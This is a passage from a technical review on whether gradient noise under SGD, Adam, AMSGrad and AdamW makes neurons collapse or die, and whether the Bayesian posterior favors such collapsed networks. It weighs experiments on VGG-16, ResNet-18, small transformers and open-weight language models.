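Chen and colleagues also lowered the learning rate from 0.1 to 0.01 after 10,000, 20,000 or 40,000 steps. Training loss and test accuracy had already leveled off by step 10,000. Networks that spent longer at the high rate had fewer independent neurons when the rate fell and reached higher test accuracy afterwards. The teacher-student model predicts this, because modes that have shrunk further take longer to return. But Chen and colleagues counted the independent neurons only before the drop, so we do not know how many returned.

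These experiments also do not show that SGD and the posterior favor different regions. Chen and colleagues did not compute λ or the free energy, or measure how much the lost neurons could have lowered the training loss. If a smaller network fits the data equally well, the missing neurons were redundant, and the posterior may favor the collapsed region too.

In networks of this size, the posterior might favor removing a neuron even if the fit became much worse. A neuron in the eighth convolutional layer of VGG-16 has about 6,900 incoming and outgoing weights. If removing it lowered λ by half that number, the complexity term would fall by about 37,000 nats with the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, enough to offset an increase of 0.75 in the average loss. The real change in λ is probably much smaller. But in the two-weight network λ did not change, so the posterior disfavored a dead neuron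 as soon as it raised the loss noticeably. In VGG-16, we would have to estimate λ before we could tell whether the posterior disfavors a dead neuron.

In their 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 without momentum for 100,000 steps, usually with a batch size of 32, and flipped labels at random. The network became sparse or low-rank in some ranges of noise and learning rate, and larger batches raised the rank, as the theory predicts. When the label noise was strong, test accuracy was highest at settings near the boundary of the low-rank region.

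Ziyin and colleagues mainly interpret these results as a failure to begin learning. Networks usually start with small weights, close to the Type-II saddle where all weights are zero, and strong noise can keep them there. They suggest this may also be why transformers need a warm-up period with a low learning rate. The ResNet-18 experiments do not demonstrate that noise disables neurons that already work, which would be a stronger effect than holding a network near its starting point.

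### Adam and its variants

Most large-scale training uses Adam or a similar optimizer instead of plain SGD. Adam divides each parameter's step by the square root of a running average of its squared gradients. Near an invariant set, the gradient perpendicular to the set shrinks in proportion to the distance from it. Adam's division can cancel much of this shrinkage, so the steps don't necessarily vanish when the noise does.

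AMSGrad, a variant of Adam, uses the largest running average reached so far, so its denominator never decreases. Once the denominator settles, AMSGrad behaves like SGD with a fixed learning rate. Ziyin and colleagues proved in 2021 that AMSGrad without momentum can converge to the maximum of the quadratic example. They also ran 2,000 simulations of 50,000 steps each, with a = −0.1 and η = 0.2:

| Optimizer | Without momentum | With momentum of 0.9 |
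|---|---|---|
| AMSGrad | converged to the maximum | converged to the maximum |
| Adam | converged to the maximum | stayed away from the maximum |

Adam's denominator can fall again as the gradients shrink, which makes each step larger relative to θ. Adam without momentum may therefore converge only temporarily.

In the 2024 paper, Ziyin and colleagues also trained two-layer networks with Adam on noisy labels, using linear, tanh, ReLU and swish activations. The networks converged to low-rank solutions in ranges of learning rate and noise similar to those for SGD. So the effect is not unique to SGD, but it can depend on the details of the optimizer. *Measuring Dead Directions* (2026) reports that with Gaussian noise on the targets, a dead direction persisted under SGD, Adam and RMSProp, but not under AdamW, which applies weight decay separately from the gradient.

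Ramachandran and Sra made the most detailed measurements on a transformer. They trained it with AdamW on modular arithmetic and tracked whether pairs of hidden units moved toward each other. They had proved that AdamW traps such a pair under a certain condition, and that condition held at 50–62% of checkpoints for two pairs they followed throughout training.

Weight decay, rather than gradient noise, pulled the units together. The loss gradient pushed them apart at 89–95% of checkpoints, and the terms from gradient noise were about 300 times smaller than those from the average motion. Most pairs that came close did so because weight decay had shrunk both units toward zero. Spikes in the training loss, about one every 680 epochs, also kept interrupting the merging.

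This favors the skeptic, but the experiment was a weak test of noise. Each batch contained 128 of the 202 training examples, so the batch gradient was close to the full gradient. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, made the noise 31 to 46 times larger, but it was still far too weak to control the motion.

### Unused neurons without batch noise

Neurons can fall out of use even without batch noise. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) trained a ReLU network on addition modulo 31, using the whole training set at every step. After training with Adam and weight decay, about 84 of the 256 neurons in the first hidden layer were nearly unused, meaning their outgoing weights had less than a tenth of the layer's average norm.

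Sager and colleagues traced this to the size of each neuron's gradient. They added the weight decay to the gradient before Adam rescaled the sum. When a neuron's gradient is small, the decay makes up most of the sum, so Adam mainly shrinks the neuron's weights. In other settings, the small constant that Adam adds to its denominator, or the decay of a trainable scaling factor for each neuron, had a similar effect.

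Rescaling the gradients so that every neuron's incoming weights received a gradient of the same size left no neuron nearly unused. The training loss changed by only a few percent, so the network had not needed the unused neurons to fit the data. Test accuracy fell from 99.8% to 97.6%. When the same rescaling was applied to a network that had already learned the task, its outgoing weights spread across the neurons again. The unused neurons could therefore recover, unlike a parameter that has rounded to exactly zero.

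These results make a simple count of unused neurons weak evidence for stochastic collapse. *Aurora* (2026) counts dead neurons in open-weight language models and finds many in the early layers of one, Rnj-1, but fewer than 0.1% per layer beyond layer ten. Nearly all the neurons that were dead on one data set were also dead on the others. *Aurora* notes that, after training, a dead neuron is difficult to distinguish from one that represents a stable feature.

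*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) added a penalty on activations to the training objective, so the objective itself encourages neurons to switch off. At the recommended penalty strength, more than 30% of neurons were inactive, and the share rose with the penalty.

Direct evidence that gradient noise kills useful neurons in large networks is therefore scarce. The counts in language models do not separate noise from other causes, and the transformer measurements suggest that weight decay is the cause. A direct test would train a large network without weight decay, vary only the gradient noise, and check whether restoring the lost neurons lowers the training loss enough to outweigh the change in λ.
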